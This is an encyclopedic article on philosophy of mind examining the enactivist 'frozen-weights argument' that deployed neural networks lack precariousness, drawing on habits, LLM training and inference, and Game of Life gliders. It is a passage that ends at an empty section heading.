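# The frozen-weights argument that deployed neural networks cannot be precarious

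## Self-maintaining systems, habits and deployed networks

The frozen-weights argument in the philosophy of mind concludes that deployed neural networks, such as those behind ChatGPT, cannot be precarious. Enactive philosophers hold that a living system lasts only because its own activity keeps it going. They call this condition precariousness, and they find it in habits as well as in organisms. According to the argument, a deployed network's tendencies depend instead on numbers stored in a file, and running the network neither sustains nor changes those numbers.

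### Closure, autonomy and sense-making

Enactivism is a school in philosophy and cognitive science that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Enactivists hold that cognition arises from the activity by which a living being keeps itself alive and deals with its surroundings.

In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) begin by asking what makes something one system. An observer sets the boundary of a river or a galaxy by convention, but they argue that a living body generates and maintains the distinction between itself and its environment. They also describe a test in which a scientist interferes with several processes one at a time and observes the effects on the others. Interfering with process A may only alter process B, as when a new thermostat setting makes a room cooler, or it may stop B altogether, as when unplugging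 the air conditioner ends temperature regulation. If B stops, A is an enabling condition of B. A group of processes is operationally closed when every member enables another member and is enabled by another member.

In a living cell, the membrane and the metabolism maintain each other in a loop. The membrane holds the cell's catalysts together, and without it they would drift apart and the reactions inside would slow or stop. Metabolism, in turn, supplies the components that repair the membrane. The cell still depends on things outside this loop. A plant, for example, needs the sun to photosynthesise, even though it does nothing to maintain the sun. The loop exists whatever an observer chooses to measure, although a scientist who ignored the membrane would probably miss it.

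Closure alone is easy to achieve, even in a system that is plainly not alive. In a cellular automaton, a grid of simple units that update by rule from their neighbours' states, each unit's equilibrium can depend on the others', so the dependencies form a loop. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add precariousness, roughly the requirement that each process would run down without the network it belongs to. A system that meets both conditions is autonomous in the enactive sense. (Engineers use the word more loosely, for any machine that works without outside control.) Thompson and Stapleton (2008) point out in *Making Sense of Sense-Making* that the closed network must also be open to matter and energy, since no physical system can keep rebuilding itself without both.

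The standard example is a bacterium in water where the concentration of sugar rises in one direction. The cell tumbles until it faces a way that increases its exposure to sugar, then swims forward. Sugar is food only in relation to a metabolism that runs on it, although its chemical structure is the same whether or not a bacterium is near. Thompson and Stapleton use the term sense-making for this kind of behaviour, in which a system responds to what is better or worse for it by a standard that its own organisation sets.

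Self-production alone would not make more sugar better for the bacterium than enough sugar, because it provides only an all-or-nothing standard, by which the cell either continues or does not. Enactivists therefore add adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate its own states and its interactions with the environment according to whether conditions are improving or getting worse.

In some species of bacteria, chemicals that resemble an attractant but that the cell cannot metabolise fail to attract it, even though they excite its sensors. This suggests that the pull of sugar depends on metabolism in those species. Di Paolo and Thompson report that researchers assumed otherwise for decades, expecting a hungry bacterium and a sated one to follow a gradient alike. An enactivist would expect the result, but because it holds only for some species, the bacterium is a better illustration of sense-making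 than a proof of it. *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account* adds the caution that the observer picks out a cell, a medium and a source of sugar, while the only distinction one can credit to the cell is that between itself and everything else.

### From metabolism to habits

The enactivists Thompson and Stapleton distinguish autonomy from autopoiesis, the biological term for a system that produces its own components and boundary, as a cell does. On their view, a neural network's lack of metabolism is not enough to rule out autonomy, so an argument about its weights is still needed. The nervous system, the immune system and an insect colony are candidates for autonomy, though none of them builds a membrane around itself. All of them still consist of living cells, so these examples weaken the link between autonomy and metabolism but do not remove it.

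Norms, the standards by which something counts as going well or badly for a system, give a further reason to look beyond metabolism. Segundo-Ortin (2020) observes in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* that if survival were the only such standard, people would care only about what helped or threatened their survival, and they would never smoke or drink. Thinking can also fail without the body failing, as when a chess player blunders but is in no metabolic danger. *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* cites the view that the opposite of cognitive success is something like a coma or a loss of coherent behaviour, whereas the opposite of biological success is illness or death.

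Habits are the enactivists' main candidate for the missing source of norms. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019) note in *The Enactive Approach to Habits* that an animal often has several equally good ways of getting food and keeps to the one it is used to. Biological need does not explain this preference, since any of the ways would meet that need.

In much of psychology, a habit is a rigid response that a familiar cue sets off. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) use a richer, enactive notion in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*. They describe a habit as a pattern of sensing and moving that grows stronger with repetition and whose stability is coupled to the stability of the mechanisms that generate it. They compare it to a trail across a meadow. Walkers wear down the grass, and the worn strip attracts more walkers, who wear it down further. In a person, nerves,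 muscles and familiar surroundings play the role of the grass. Playing the cello maintains the bodily structures that make playing possible, and those structures make the cellist more likely to play again.

*Bringing Forth Within* quotes Barandiaran's remark that a habit is "both the cause and the consequence of its own enactment". *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, a paper on robot control, treats the habit as the basic unit of sensorimotor life, as the self-producing cell is of biological life. Like a cell, a habit persists under some conditions and fades under others. Those conditions give it a standard of its own, which can clash with the standards of the body that carries it, so a habit can flourish by its own standard while harming the body it depends on. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese mention a video-game player who died of exhaustion after two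 days of continuous play.

Most habits belong to a larger network of habits. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese imagine a professional cellist who also climbs mountains. Her two sets of habits support or obstruct each other, depending on rehearsals and hand injuries. On their account, the person strives to keep the whole network coherent, and she may give up one habit for the sake of the rest.

Enactive writers differ in how far they allow that a system with no metabolism could have habits of this sort. Di Paolo, in *Extended Life* (2008), argues that the thing that thinks need not coincide with the organism, and that several autonomous identities can overlap. Egbert and Barandiaran study self-maintaining patterns of behaviour in a simulated robot, which has no metabolism. Di Paolo and Thompson are more guarded. They argue that a model of an autonomous system is not autonomous just because it models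 one, as a computer model of a river is not a river. They also suspect that full autonomy needs a material system organised in a way that computers typically are not. But their reservation concerns how computers work. The definition of a habit does not include metabolism, so lacking one does not by itself rule a system out.

### Training and the parameter file

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one set of numbers into another. Its designers fix the order of the operations, but the result also depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A large language model is a neural network that operates on text. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny that such models are autonomous agents. Their paper, *Transforming Agency*, explains in detail how the models work, using OpenAI's GPT-3 as the example. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and newer models far surpass it, but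 OpenAI published its design in some detail, and the basic cycle has stayed the same.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Before training they have random values, and the output is nonsense. Training software then feeds in a stretch of text, such as "Elephants don't play", and compares the network's prediction with the word that actually came next. Suppose that word was "chess" (the phrase is the title of a well-known robotics paper) and that the untrained network gave it almost no probability. A procedure known as backpropagation works out, for every parameter, which small change would have reduced the error, and the software makes all the changes at once. In symbols, one step of the simplest version is

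θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the whole list of parameters, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for a small number that sets the size of the step. For GPT-3 the training text came to about 300 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words into which the software divides its input, and the calculation took some 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Developers usually go on to train a model on examples of particular tasks and on people's ratings of its answers. These later stages change the parameters too.

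When training stops, the developer saves the final parameter values in a file, or often a set of files. The file consists of large tables of numbers, with each table labeled to show where in the network it belongs. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, GPT-3's weights would fill about 350 gigabytes. The file contains no record of the training text as such and does nothing by itself. To use the model, an operator starts a program that copies the tables from storage into the processors' working memory and carries out the network's operations. The file stays unchanged, and any number of machines can load copies of it.

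A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Developers save checkpoints at intervals during training, often with the extra information needed to resume, so that they do not lose months of work to a hardware fault and can return to an earlier version if a later one is worse. The model that the public eventually uses is one of these checkpoints.

### How a model runs

Running a trained network on new input is called inference, and in a model with frozen weights it changes none of the parameters. In GPT-3, for example, the program splits the user's text into tokens and replaces each with a list of 12,288 numbers that places the token in relation to the rest of the vocabulary. These lists pass through 96 successive blocks of calculation. In each block, an operation called attention combines information from different positions in the text, and a further set of weighted connections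 transforms the result. The model then produces a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The program picks one, more or less at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. It repeats the process on the longer text until a special token marks the end or the text reaches its maximum length.

A model's context is the text it can draw on at a given step, including what it has already produced. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, and current models accept far more. A chatbot can use a name the user gave earlier, although no weight has changed, because the name is still in the text that goes through the network. For the same reason, a few worked examples at the start of a request can improve the answers that follow. These effects disappear in a new conversation that doesn't include that text. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the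 hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and gets by on notes and photographs. Some products add such notes by saving summaries of past conversations in a separate store and copying them into the context later.

Barandiaran and Almendros also write that the model has no internal state, which needs a small qualification. For each token, attention computes a "key", which is used to determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a "value", the information it passes on to them. In models like GPT-3, later tokens do not affect the keys and values of earlier ones, so the program can store and reuse them instead of recomputing them for every new token. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the conversation and is a state of the running system while it exists. But the program can delete the cache and recompute it from the context and the weights, which takes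 extra time.

During a single episode, the context gets longer and the cache fills up while the weights stay the same. A provider may later train on records of conversations, but that is a separate process that produces a new set of weights.

The trained network nevertheless has dispositions, which are standing tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. Given "Elephants don't play", it tends to continue with "chess". It acquired this tendency through long repetition and correction, and the tendency produces different results in different contexts. People describe habits in much the same way. An enactive habit, though, is a pattern whose performance helps sustain what makes that performance possible. Could a trained network's dispositions be habits in this sense?

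## The argument and its premises

According to the frozen-weights argument, deployed neural networks could not have habits in this sense, because such habits are precarious and a deployed network's dispositions are not. The argument has four steps.

1. A disposition is precarious only if its persistence depends on its own exercise.
2. A deployed network's parameter file fixes its dispositions.
3. The file persists unchanged whether or not anyone runs the network.
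4. So the network's dispositions do not depend on their exercise, and they are not precarious.

A cellist who stops playing gradually loses the ability to play. But if nobody runs a language model for a year and the operator then loads the file again, the model will be just as likely as before to complete "Elephants don't play" with "chess". It also wouldn't become more likely to do so if a million users typed the phrase.

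The papers closest to this argument each contain some of its steps, and some use those steps to support other conclusions.

### How the conclusion follows

According to the first premise, a disposition is precarious only if it depends on being exercised. If the other two premises establish that a network's dispositions do not depend on being exercised, then those dispositions are not precarious.

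A disposition can go unexercised in two ways. The network may be idle, or it may run only on inputs unrelated to the disposition, as when every user asks for recipes and nobody mentions elephants. The third premise covers both cases, since neither idleness nor a year of recipe requests changes the file. Because the file determines the disposition, the disposition also persists.

Here "fixes" must mean that the file, given a suitable program and machine, is enough to determine how the network tends to respond to any context. If the file were only one contributor among several, the others might need exercise. The network's behaviour can still vary, since a chatbot that picks up a user's name from its context is exercising a disposition it already had. The second premise also implies that a network has dispositions while nobody is running it, just as a glass in a cupboard is fragile while nobody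 is dropping it. Anyone who thinks only a running network has dispositions will reject the premise.

The first premise gives only a necessary condition for being precarious, so the argument does not apply to a network whose dispositions did fade without use. Such a network might still fail to be precarious for some other reason.

### Networks as deployed and networks in general

The third premise describes a practice. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) sums it up by describing a language model as "trained once, frozen and deployed". Taken this way, the premises support the conclusion that networks as companies now deploy them are not precarious, which is weaker than the conclusion that neural networks cannot be precarious at all.

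The modest conclusion does not imply the strong one, though the two are easy to confuse. If the first two premises are true by definition, then necessarily any network with frozen weights has dispositions that are not precarious. A frozen network cannot be precarious in the same sense that a bachelor cannot be married, but a bachelor can marry and an operator can unfreeze a network. The strong conclusion would require a different third premise, that no network's parameters could ever depend on use for their persistence. That premise does not follow from how companies happen to run their products, and the weights of all these networks changed constantly during training.

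*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* also describes an experiment that challenges the argument's use of "cannot". A model with 27 billion parameters diagnosed its own failures during a conversation and edited the weights responsible for them, without the usual training procedure. In one version, the model checked each edit on practice problems before submitting it, and the edited model then replaced the one in use. The researchers tested the model in use on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each, and report a significant improvement.

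In this set-up, running a network does lead to a change in its weights, so the third premise is false of it. Yet the edited weights can be stored like any others, and nothing in the procedure makes the improvement fade if it goes unused. The experiment shows that a network can alter its own dispositions, but not that it must keep exercising them to retain them. The strong conclusion would be false only if a network that had to do this were possible.

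### What a model contributes to its own upkeep

Barandiaran and Almendros come closest to making the whole argument. They test language models against three conditions for agency that Barandiaran proposed with Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde in 2009. An agent must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings (individuality), have norms that arise from what keeps it going (normativity), and be the source of its interactions with its environment (interactional asymmetry). They judge that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third.

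On individuality, they conclude that a model is not the product of its own activity and that its activity does not even directly affect it. Its existence and maintenance depend on people and their tools. They add that, after training, processing a text leaves no trace in the model except the output that goes back in as new input. This observation is part of the argument's third premise.

Reliance on outside help can't disqualify the model, since a plant relies on the sun, which it does nothing to maintain. The relevant difference is that a plant's metabolism helps keep the plant alive, while running a frozen model does nothing, at least directly, to preserve its weights. Put this way, the verdict on individuality is close to step 4. But Barandiaran and Almendros apply it to the model as a whole, and they find it hard to say what the whole is. It might be the text as the network transforms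 it, the fixed series of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware that carries out those operations. The numbered argument avoids this difficulty because it concerns only dispositions and locates them in the file, but much then depends on whether the dispositions are in the file.

In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) discuss newer products, including chatbots that keep memories of a user and models that developers fine-tune on a particular user's material. They describe these systems as adaptable but deny that they are autonomous, on the same grounds as in Barandiaran's earlier work. The two claims are consistent, because a system can adjust to its circumstances without doing anything to keep itself in existence.

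Fixed weights also appear in an argument against machine consciousness. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, who had worked with Google's language model LaMDA, claimed that it was sentient. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, replied that no such model could be. Their main case rests on Integrated Information Theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly a system's parts are causally connected. One of their several further considerations is that a model's weights no longer change after training unless a researcher fine-tunes it. They find this hard to reconcile with human consciousness, which past experience strongly shapes.

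Shardlow and Przybyła start from the same technical fact as the frozen-weights argument, but they use it to show that the model cannot learn from experience, which is separate from precariousness. The hero of *Memento* cannot form new memories, yet he is as mortal as anyone else. A self-editing model improves through its own activity, but its weights will keep indefinitely on a disk. So even if Shardlow and Przybyła are right about consciousness, they have not shown that a model lacks precariousness, and they do not claim to.

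### The further step to norms

Barandiaran and Almendros introduce precariousness when discussing normativity. They argue that an agent is always at risk of degrading unless it acts in certain ways, and that its sensitivity to that risk gives it norms. They say ChatGPT "operates without such precariousness" and does not set its own goals. These claims suggest two more steps for the numbered argument.

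5. A system has norms of its own only if it is precarious.
6. So a deployed network has no norms of its own.

Step 6 does not follow from steps 4 and 5 alone. Step 4 concerns dispositions, but step 5 concerns whole systems, which might be precarious in other respects. The argument also needs the premise that nothing else belonging to the network is precarious, including the process that exists while it runs.

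Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, give the usual enactive case for step 5. An agent that has to maintain itself, like the bacterium in search of sugar, can succeed or fail at this whatever anyone else wants from it. An agent whose actions made no difference to whether it continued would lack this source of norms, but it might still have others. Many philosophers hold that a heart is supposed to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so, and on a view like that a network's training history might give it norms even if it were not precarious. An enactivist would probably answer that such norms belong to whoever did the training. Step 5 assumes the enactivist side of this old dispute in the philosophy of biology.

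Rafiee and Sutton also draw a distinction that helps in weighing the verdict on normativity, between whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether its criteria for success come from the system itself. On both questions, Barandiaran and Almendros offer evidence from ChatGPT, which they observe does not notice its mistakes unless someone asks it to look for them, and whose loss function (the measure of error that guides training) is entirely external to its operations. The first point is weak because their own paper describes newer "reasoning" models with planning and self-checking built in. The second is stronger, since even a model that checks its work thoroughly may still be applying a standard that people chose.

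The second point also does not depend on frozen weights, because developers choose the loss function for training, when the weights are changing. The third premise would not apply to a network that kept learning for years from a reward its developers had chosen, but by this test the network would still have no norms of its own. Step 6 could therefore be true even if the frozen-weights argument failed, but its defenders would have to support it in another way.

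### Precariousness and linguistic agency

Birhane and McGann (2024) come closer to the strong conclusion in *Large Models of What*, where they criticise the idea that language models have mastered human language. In their view, people who claim this assume that a language is a distinct and complete thing that a model could capture, and that data could contain everything essential about it. Birhane and McGann regard language as something people do together, and they identify three characteristics of it that models lack: embodiment, participation and precariousness. They call these "likely incompatible in principle with current architectures".

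This claim goes beyond how companies deploy models, but it is hedged with "likely" and limited to current architectures. Birhane and McGann also address whether a model can be a linguistic agent. They argue that a model does not produce itself, so it has no self-production to lose and nothing is at stake for it in a conversation. That argument does not depend on frozen weights. Frozen weights would be poor support for a claim about architecture in any case, because the same architecture, or layout of a network's operations, has changing weights during training and fixed weights in deployment.

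In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) turn the three characteristics into criteria that an engineer could check. They define an artificial system as precarious if it regulates the conditions for its own continuation, those conditions can fail, and the prospect of failure, which depends partly on what the system does, shapes its later behaviour. Chat models that keep nothing between conversations fail the criteria for all three characteristics. Personal assistants that save notes about their user meet the criteria for participation but not for the other two, so adding a memory does not make a model precarious even by this fairly generous standard.

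However, six published systems meet all the criteria, and several use language models. In one, DECIDE-SIM, four language-model agents each have a supply of power that shrinks every turn. An agent whose power reaches zero shuts down permanently, but the agents can negotiate and transfer power to one another. Chen and Chen are strict about permanence, and they count language agents in a version of the game *Among Us* as only partly precarious because elimination there is just one event in a game that the agents' teams are trying to win.

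These systems look like counter-examples to the strong conclusion, and perhaps to the modest one. But the power supply in DECIDE-SIM is a quantity in a simulation, and the designers decided what happens when it runs out. A shutdown ends the agent's part in the simulation without erasing the weights of the language model behind it, so the model's dispositions do not depend on the agent's success. The simulated individual may be precarious, because its future depends on its actions. Di Paolo and Thompson's remark that a model of a river is not a river suggests that they would not count this as real precariousness. Anyone who calls an artificial system precarious, or denies that it is, therefore needs to specify which part of it they mean.

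Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, rejects Birhane and McGann's position altogether in *Large Language Models (LLMs)*. He was responding to a summary of their paper on Irving Wladawsky-Berger's blog (2024), and the summary shaped his objection. Wladawsky-Berger describes precariousness as the ambiguity and friction that arise when people try to coordinate, and does not suggest that anything might cease to exist. He also traces the two assumptions about completeness to a computational theory of mind, which treats the mind as an information processor.

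Downes replies that he knows of nobody who thinks language models are complete with respect to language or data. He takes "computational" in the sense at issue to require something like a complete system of rules, so in his view language models are not computational. As a counter-example, he refers to another note in the same issue of his newsletter, OLDaily (2024), which discusses the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that beliefs and desires are dispositions. Downes suggests there that a neural network's characteristic response to the right sort of input could be such a disposition.

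This fails as an objection about precariousness. Both sides can agree that networks have dispositions, and the second premise of the frozen-weights argument depends on their having them. A counter-example would have to be a disposition that lasts only because the network keeps exercising it, and Downes does not discuss what makes dispositions last. Birhane and McGann also do not need the claim about rules that he attacks. If language is an activity that is never finished, neither a rulebook nor a statistical model can capture it completely. Downes may well be right that few researchers would openly endorse either assumption, but people can rely on assumptions they would not endorse.

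Downes's view is more of a threat to step 5. If wanting something is just having the right dispositions, it doesn't matter what sustains them, and a network could have desires without being precarious. Downes asserts this view more than he argues for it, and he adds that the network's response would come with "a certain phenomenal feel", which is a large assumption. Still, a worked-out version would leave steps 1 to 4 intact and block the inference from them to norms.

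### Where the main replies aim

Human habits offer a possible counterexample to the first premise. People can often ride a bicycle after years without practice. If riding a bicycle is still a precarious habit, then precariousness does not require constant exercise, and the premise needs weakening or a different sense of "precarious".

Critics who appeal to the running process dispute the second premise. They argue that a network's dispositions belong partly to what happens during a running episode, when the model repeatedly takes its own output as input. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* contains an unusual version of this reply. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and large parallel systems do not always add in the same order. The network can amplify these tiny differences until the output changes. Shardlow and Przybyła's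 claim that the same prompt must always yield the same probabilities is therefore not strictly true of real machines. The paper proposes that a process nobody can repeat has something "mortal" about it. Even if that is right, an unrepeatable process need not do anything to sustain itself.

The reply from hardware also targets the second premise. A file on its own doesn't respond to anything, so one could say that the dispositions belong to the powered machine, which does wear out and need repair. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer with their remark that the hardware's operations are indifferent to what it is processing.

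Two other replies challenge the third premise. One is that companies pay to keep models that people use and may withdraw those that nobody wants, so a file's survival does depend on use, through its owner's decisions. The other is that some networks' weights change while they run. In such a network, new learning might overwrite a disposition that the network had stopped exercising, whereas the disposition would have stayed intact in the file if the network had been switched off.

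## What precariousness means

The replies to the frozen-weights argument use "precarious" in different senses. A server can break down and a skill can fade without practice, but only the fading skill has much to do with premise 1. Enactivists took the idea of precariousness from the philosopher Hans Jonas and later gave it a technical definition.

### Existence as a task

Jonas, writing in the 1960s, started from metabolism. A stone persists by remaining the same matter, whereas an organism constantly replaces its matter, so what persists while it lives is its form. The organism has a kind of freedom because it doesn't depend on any particular molecules, but it must keep finding new ones or die. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom".

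In *Extended Life*, Di Paolo reads Jonas as saying that new forms of life gained more freedom, but that this also made them more precarious. An animal can perceive food or danger at a distance and act before it makes contact, but moving takes a lot of energy and exposes it to new risks. Di Paolo's own example is the water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater from a bubble of air trapped in the hairs on its abdomen. Oxygen from the water refills the bubble as the insect breathes, so the insect can stay under for much longer, but this may be a riskier way to breathe.

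Di Paolo writes that without precarious conditions there would be no life at all, only "indifferent permanence", so an organism would not be better off without the risk. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) makes a similar point against the popular idea that life is essentially about stability. If it were, lifeless matter would already have what organisms strive for and never reach.

"Indifferent permanence" seems a good description of a parameter file on a disk, which may be part of the frozen-weights argument's appeal. But the phrase provides no way to check whether a given system is precarious.

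### Di Paolo's definition

*Extended Life* also defines circumstances as precarious when a system's processes, taken in isolation, "will tend to run down or extinguish in the absence of the organization" they belong to, "in an otherwise equivalent physical situation". The organisation is the pattern of dependence among the processes.

The definition amounts to a thought experiment about whether the separate processes would carry on if the organisation were removed and everything else stayed the same. The other conditions have to stay the same because a plant dying in a dark cupboard shows only that it needs light. A test for precariousness would leave the light on and break up the network of processes, for example by grinding up a leaf and leaving the pieces in sunlit water. The leaf's chemistry would soon fail because its processes depended on one another as well as on the sun.

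Di Paolo applies the definition to self-sustaining patterns of activity in an artificial neural network and in Bittorio, a simple cellular automaton from *The Embodied Mind*. These patterns may be operationally closed, but the rules that turn one state into the next hold whether or not the patterns exist. If those rules are among the system's processes, the system isn't precarious, because the patterns don't sustain the rules.

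The same pattern can be precarious or not, depending on what one counts as its processes. In a language model, the weights relate to the activity of a running episode roughly as Bittorio's rules relate to its patterns. Two people could therefore agree on every technical fact about the model and still disagree about whether it is precarious, because one is thinking of the weights and the other of the activity.

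Some writers define the term more loosely. *Enactive and simondonian reflections on mental disorders* describes a precarious network as one that needs exchanges with its environment, such as sunlight, oxygen and nutrients, to endure. A refrigerator would count as precarious under this definition, since it stops without electricity. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* applies the word to environmental conditions in which a system has to work to keep itself alive. By this standard, an animal might be precarious in a desert but not in a well-run zoo. Di Paolo's definition avoids both results because it concerns what the organisation contributes when the surroundings are held fixed.

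### The glider

Much of the detailed work on precariousness uses the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented. It consists of a grid of squares, each either "live" or "dead", and each square has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) gives the update rule in three parts:

- A live square with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies.
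- A live square with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

All the squares update at once. Nothing else ever happens in the game, and "live" and "dead" are only labels.

A glider is a pattern of five live squares. According to *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015), gliders arise naturally from small random scatterings of live squares. The diagram shows one step in a glider's movement, with each O marking a live square.

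```
. O .        . . .
. . O        O . O
O O O   →    . O O
. . .        . O .
```

The top square on the left and the square at the left end of the row of three each have only one live neighbour, so they die. Two dead squares each have exactly three live neighbours, so they come alive. The other three live squares survive, which makes five again. After four steps the original shape reappears one square further along the diagonal, and after twelve the glider occupies none of the squares it started on. It resembles an organism as Jonas described it in that its form persists while its material changes.

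Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, has long used the glider as a model of an individual that emerges from simpler parts. In his analysis, a process is an application of the update rule to a patch of nine squares. Each process brings the central square to life, kills it, keeps it alive or keeps it dead. One process enables another when it produces a square that the other requires at the next step. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, compares this to the way one chemical reaction can produce an ingredient for another. Dead squares matter as much as live ones, because one extra live neighbour can change the result.

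Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul worked out the complete network of dependencies in a glider (*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, 2024). A glider on an empty grid has only one possible future. To cover other surroundings, they left some squares at its edge unspecified and traced what followed from different ways of filling them in. The resulting network has 352 processes and 5,912 dependency links. Thirty-two of the processes depend on others but enable nothing further in the glider. These processes involve "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves, so they are not part of the closed network.

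The three researchers then used this network to calculate which surroundings a glider can survive. They considered a region of 78 squares, made up of the glider and two layers around it. They needed the outer layer because it affects the squares the glider is about to move into. There are 2⁷⁸, or about 3 × 10²³, ways to fill the region, and about 1.44 × 10¹⁷ of them have a glider at the centre. The glider survives to the next step in about 1.83 × 10¹⁴ (0.13 per cent) of those.

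This percentage shows that the glider's organisation can continue in only a narrow range of conditions. It doesn't predict how long a glider will last, because it gives every arrangement of the surrounding squares equal weight. A real run of the game might contain mostly empty space, and a glider alone on an infinite grid would go on forever.

Beer and his colleagues call this limit intrinsic because it follows from the glider's own organisation. An extrinsic limit is imposed from outside, as when a modeller decides that a simulated cell has "died" once some chemical falls below a chosen level. The agents in DECIDE-SIM, which shut down when their power reaches zero, have an extrinsic limit. Even the glider's limit depends partly on the observer. Beer and his colleagues count any disruption of its organisation as the end of the glider. If they had allowed the glider to break up and immediately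 re-form, the limit would be different.

### Three kinds of fragility

In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) use the glider to distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They argue that each depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which are emergent. The emergent aspects can disintegrate without ongoing maintenance.

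Systemic fragility concerns the system as a whole. A glider can hit something and break up while the grid remains. Beer and colleagues say that a system can be precarious in this way only if its identity emerges from a substrate into which it can decay. If a programmer had instead made the glider a basic object in the game, like a piece in chess, a rule could still remove it, but it could not fall apart into squares.

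Processual fragility, the kind Di Paolo's definition describes, concerns the processes that make up the system. A live square survives in a glider because other processes have given it the right number of live neighbours, and on its own it would die at the next step. The update rule is hardwired, while the particular births, deaths and survivals are emergent. Someone who counted the rule as the glider's constituent process could use Di Paolo's point about Bittorio to deny that the glider is precarious.

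Thermodynamic fragility concerns the physical material. A living thing needs a steady supply of energy to keep itself far from equilibrium, the state in which differences in temperature and concentration have evened out. The Game of Life has no energy, and neither its squares nor its rule can wear out. A glider can therefore illustrate thermodynamic fragility only by analogy. Its live squares disappear without support, somewhat as an organism's molecules break down without replacement.

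On this reading, the kinds of fragility can occur separately. A ring of dancers ceases to exist when they let go of one another's hands, even if each of them keeps dancing, so the ring has systemic but not processual fragility. Hot coffee has only thermodynamic fragility, because it cools but no network of processes was keeping it hot. A system with processual fragility also has systemic fragility, because if its processes depend on one another, the failure of a few can spread until the whole system is gone. In organisms, thermodynamic fragility explains much of the other two kinds, since processes need constant renewal when their materials decay. In the Game of Life, the update rule creates the same need without any thermodynamics.

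Even a system as simple as a candle flame can be fragile in all three ways. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* describes how a flame keeps its temperature above the threshold for combustion. Its heat vaporises wax and creates a current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. Burning the vapour produces the heat needed to vaporise more wax, so the flame would soon go out without either.

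| System | Can be destroyed | Systemic fragility | Processual fragility | Thermodynamic fragility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stone | Yes | No, it needs no upkeep | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | Yes | Yes, heat and fuel vapour sustain each other | Yes |
| Glider | Yes | Yes, it can break up into squares | Yes for births and survivals, no for the update rule | Only by analogy |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, its reactions supply one another | Yes |

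### The sense that premise 1 needs

According to premise 1, a disposition is precarious only if its persistence depends on its own exercise. This requires processual fragility, the kind a cellist's skill has. Systemic fragility can't support the premise, because something can be liable to fall apart whether or not anyone exercises it. Neither can thermodynamic fragility. A disk decays whether it sits in a drawer or runs in a server, so the wear on computers doesn't make their dispositions depend on being exercised.

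Di Paolo's definition still differs from the premise because it refers to the organisation of a whole system, while the premise refers to the exercise of a single disposition. A cellist who also climbs might keep her ability to play partly because climbing keeps her fingers strong. Premise 1 should therefore allow a precarious disposition to depend on the exercise of other dispositions in the same network. The frozen-weights argument still holds after this change, because running a frozen network does not change the file, whatever the input.

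A system can therefore be destructible without being precarious. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* distinguishes two problems that living systems face. They are delicate, meaning outside forces can easily disrupt or destroy them, and dissipative, meaning they need outside energy to keep going. A wine glass is delicate, but it doesn't have to do anything to remain a glass. Someone can delete a parameter file in a second, but until then it persists whether or not anyone runs the model.

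### Precariousness without agency

A candle flame is precarious, but nobody thinks it is an agent, so precariousness can't be sufficient for agency. *Pregnant Agencies* tries to separate organisms from flames by arguing that all systems far from equilibrium tend to decay, but only living systems actively counteract this. It says they do so by managing a tension between producing themselves and keeping themselves distinct from their surroundings, since too much of either would destroy the other. But a flame draws in the oxygen that keeps it burning, which looks like counteracting decay, so the argument needs an account of what "actively" means.

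Di Paolo calls a system adaptive if, when it gets close to the limits of what it can survive, it slows or reverses the tendencies that would take it past them. A system could produce itself without being adaptive, but it might then survive only as long as its surroundings happened to suit it.

Di Paolo reserves the word "agent" for a system that also regulates its exchange with its environment, according to norms that come from its own adaptivity. A bacterium and the water around it are always affecting each other, and neither has a special role in that exchange. But when the bacterium swims towards sugar, it regulates the exchange by changing what it will encounter next.

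The glider doesn't seem to qualify, because it appears to lack any tendency to respond to danger in ways that reduce it. It is sensitive to the squares immediately around it, but Beer and colleagues note that it can't sense the outer layer, which helps determine whether it survives. That limitation alone doesn't rule the glider out, because they also cite earlier models in which an agent could stay viable without sensing its limits directly, for instance by responding to something else that was a good enough guide to them.

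### Whether norms depend on precariousness

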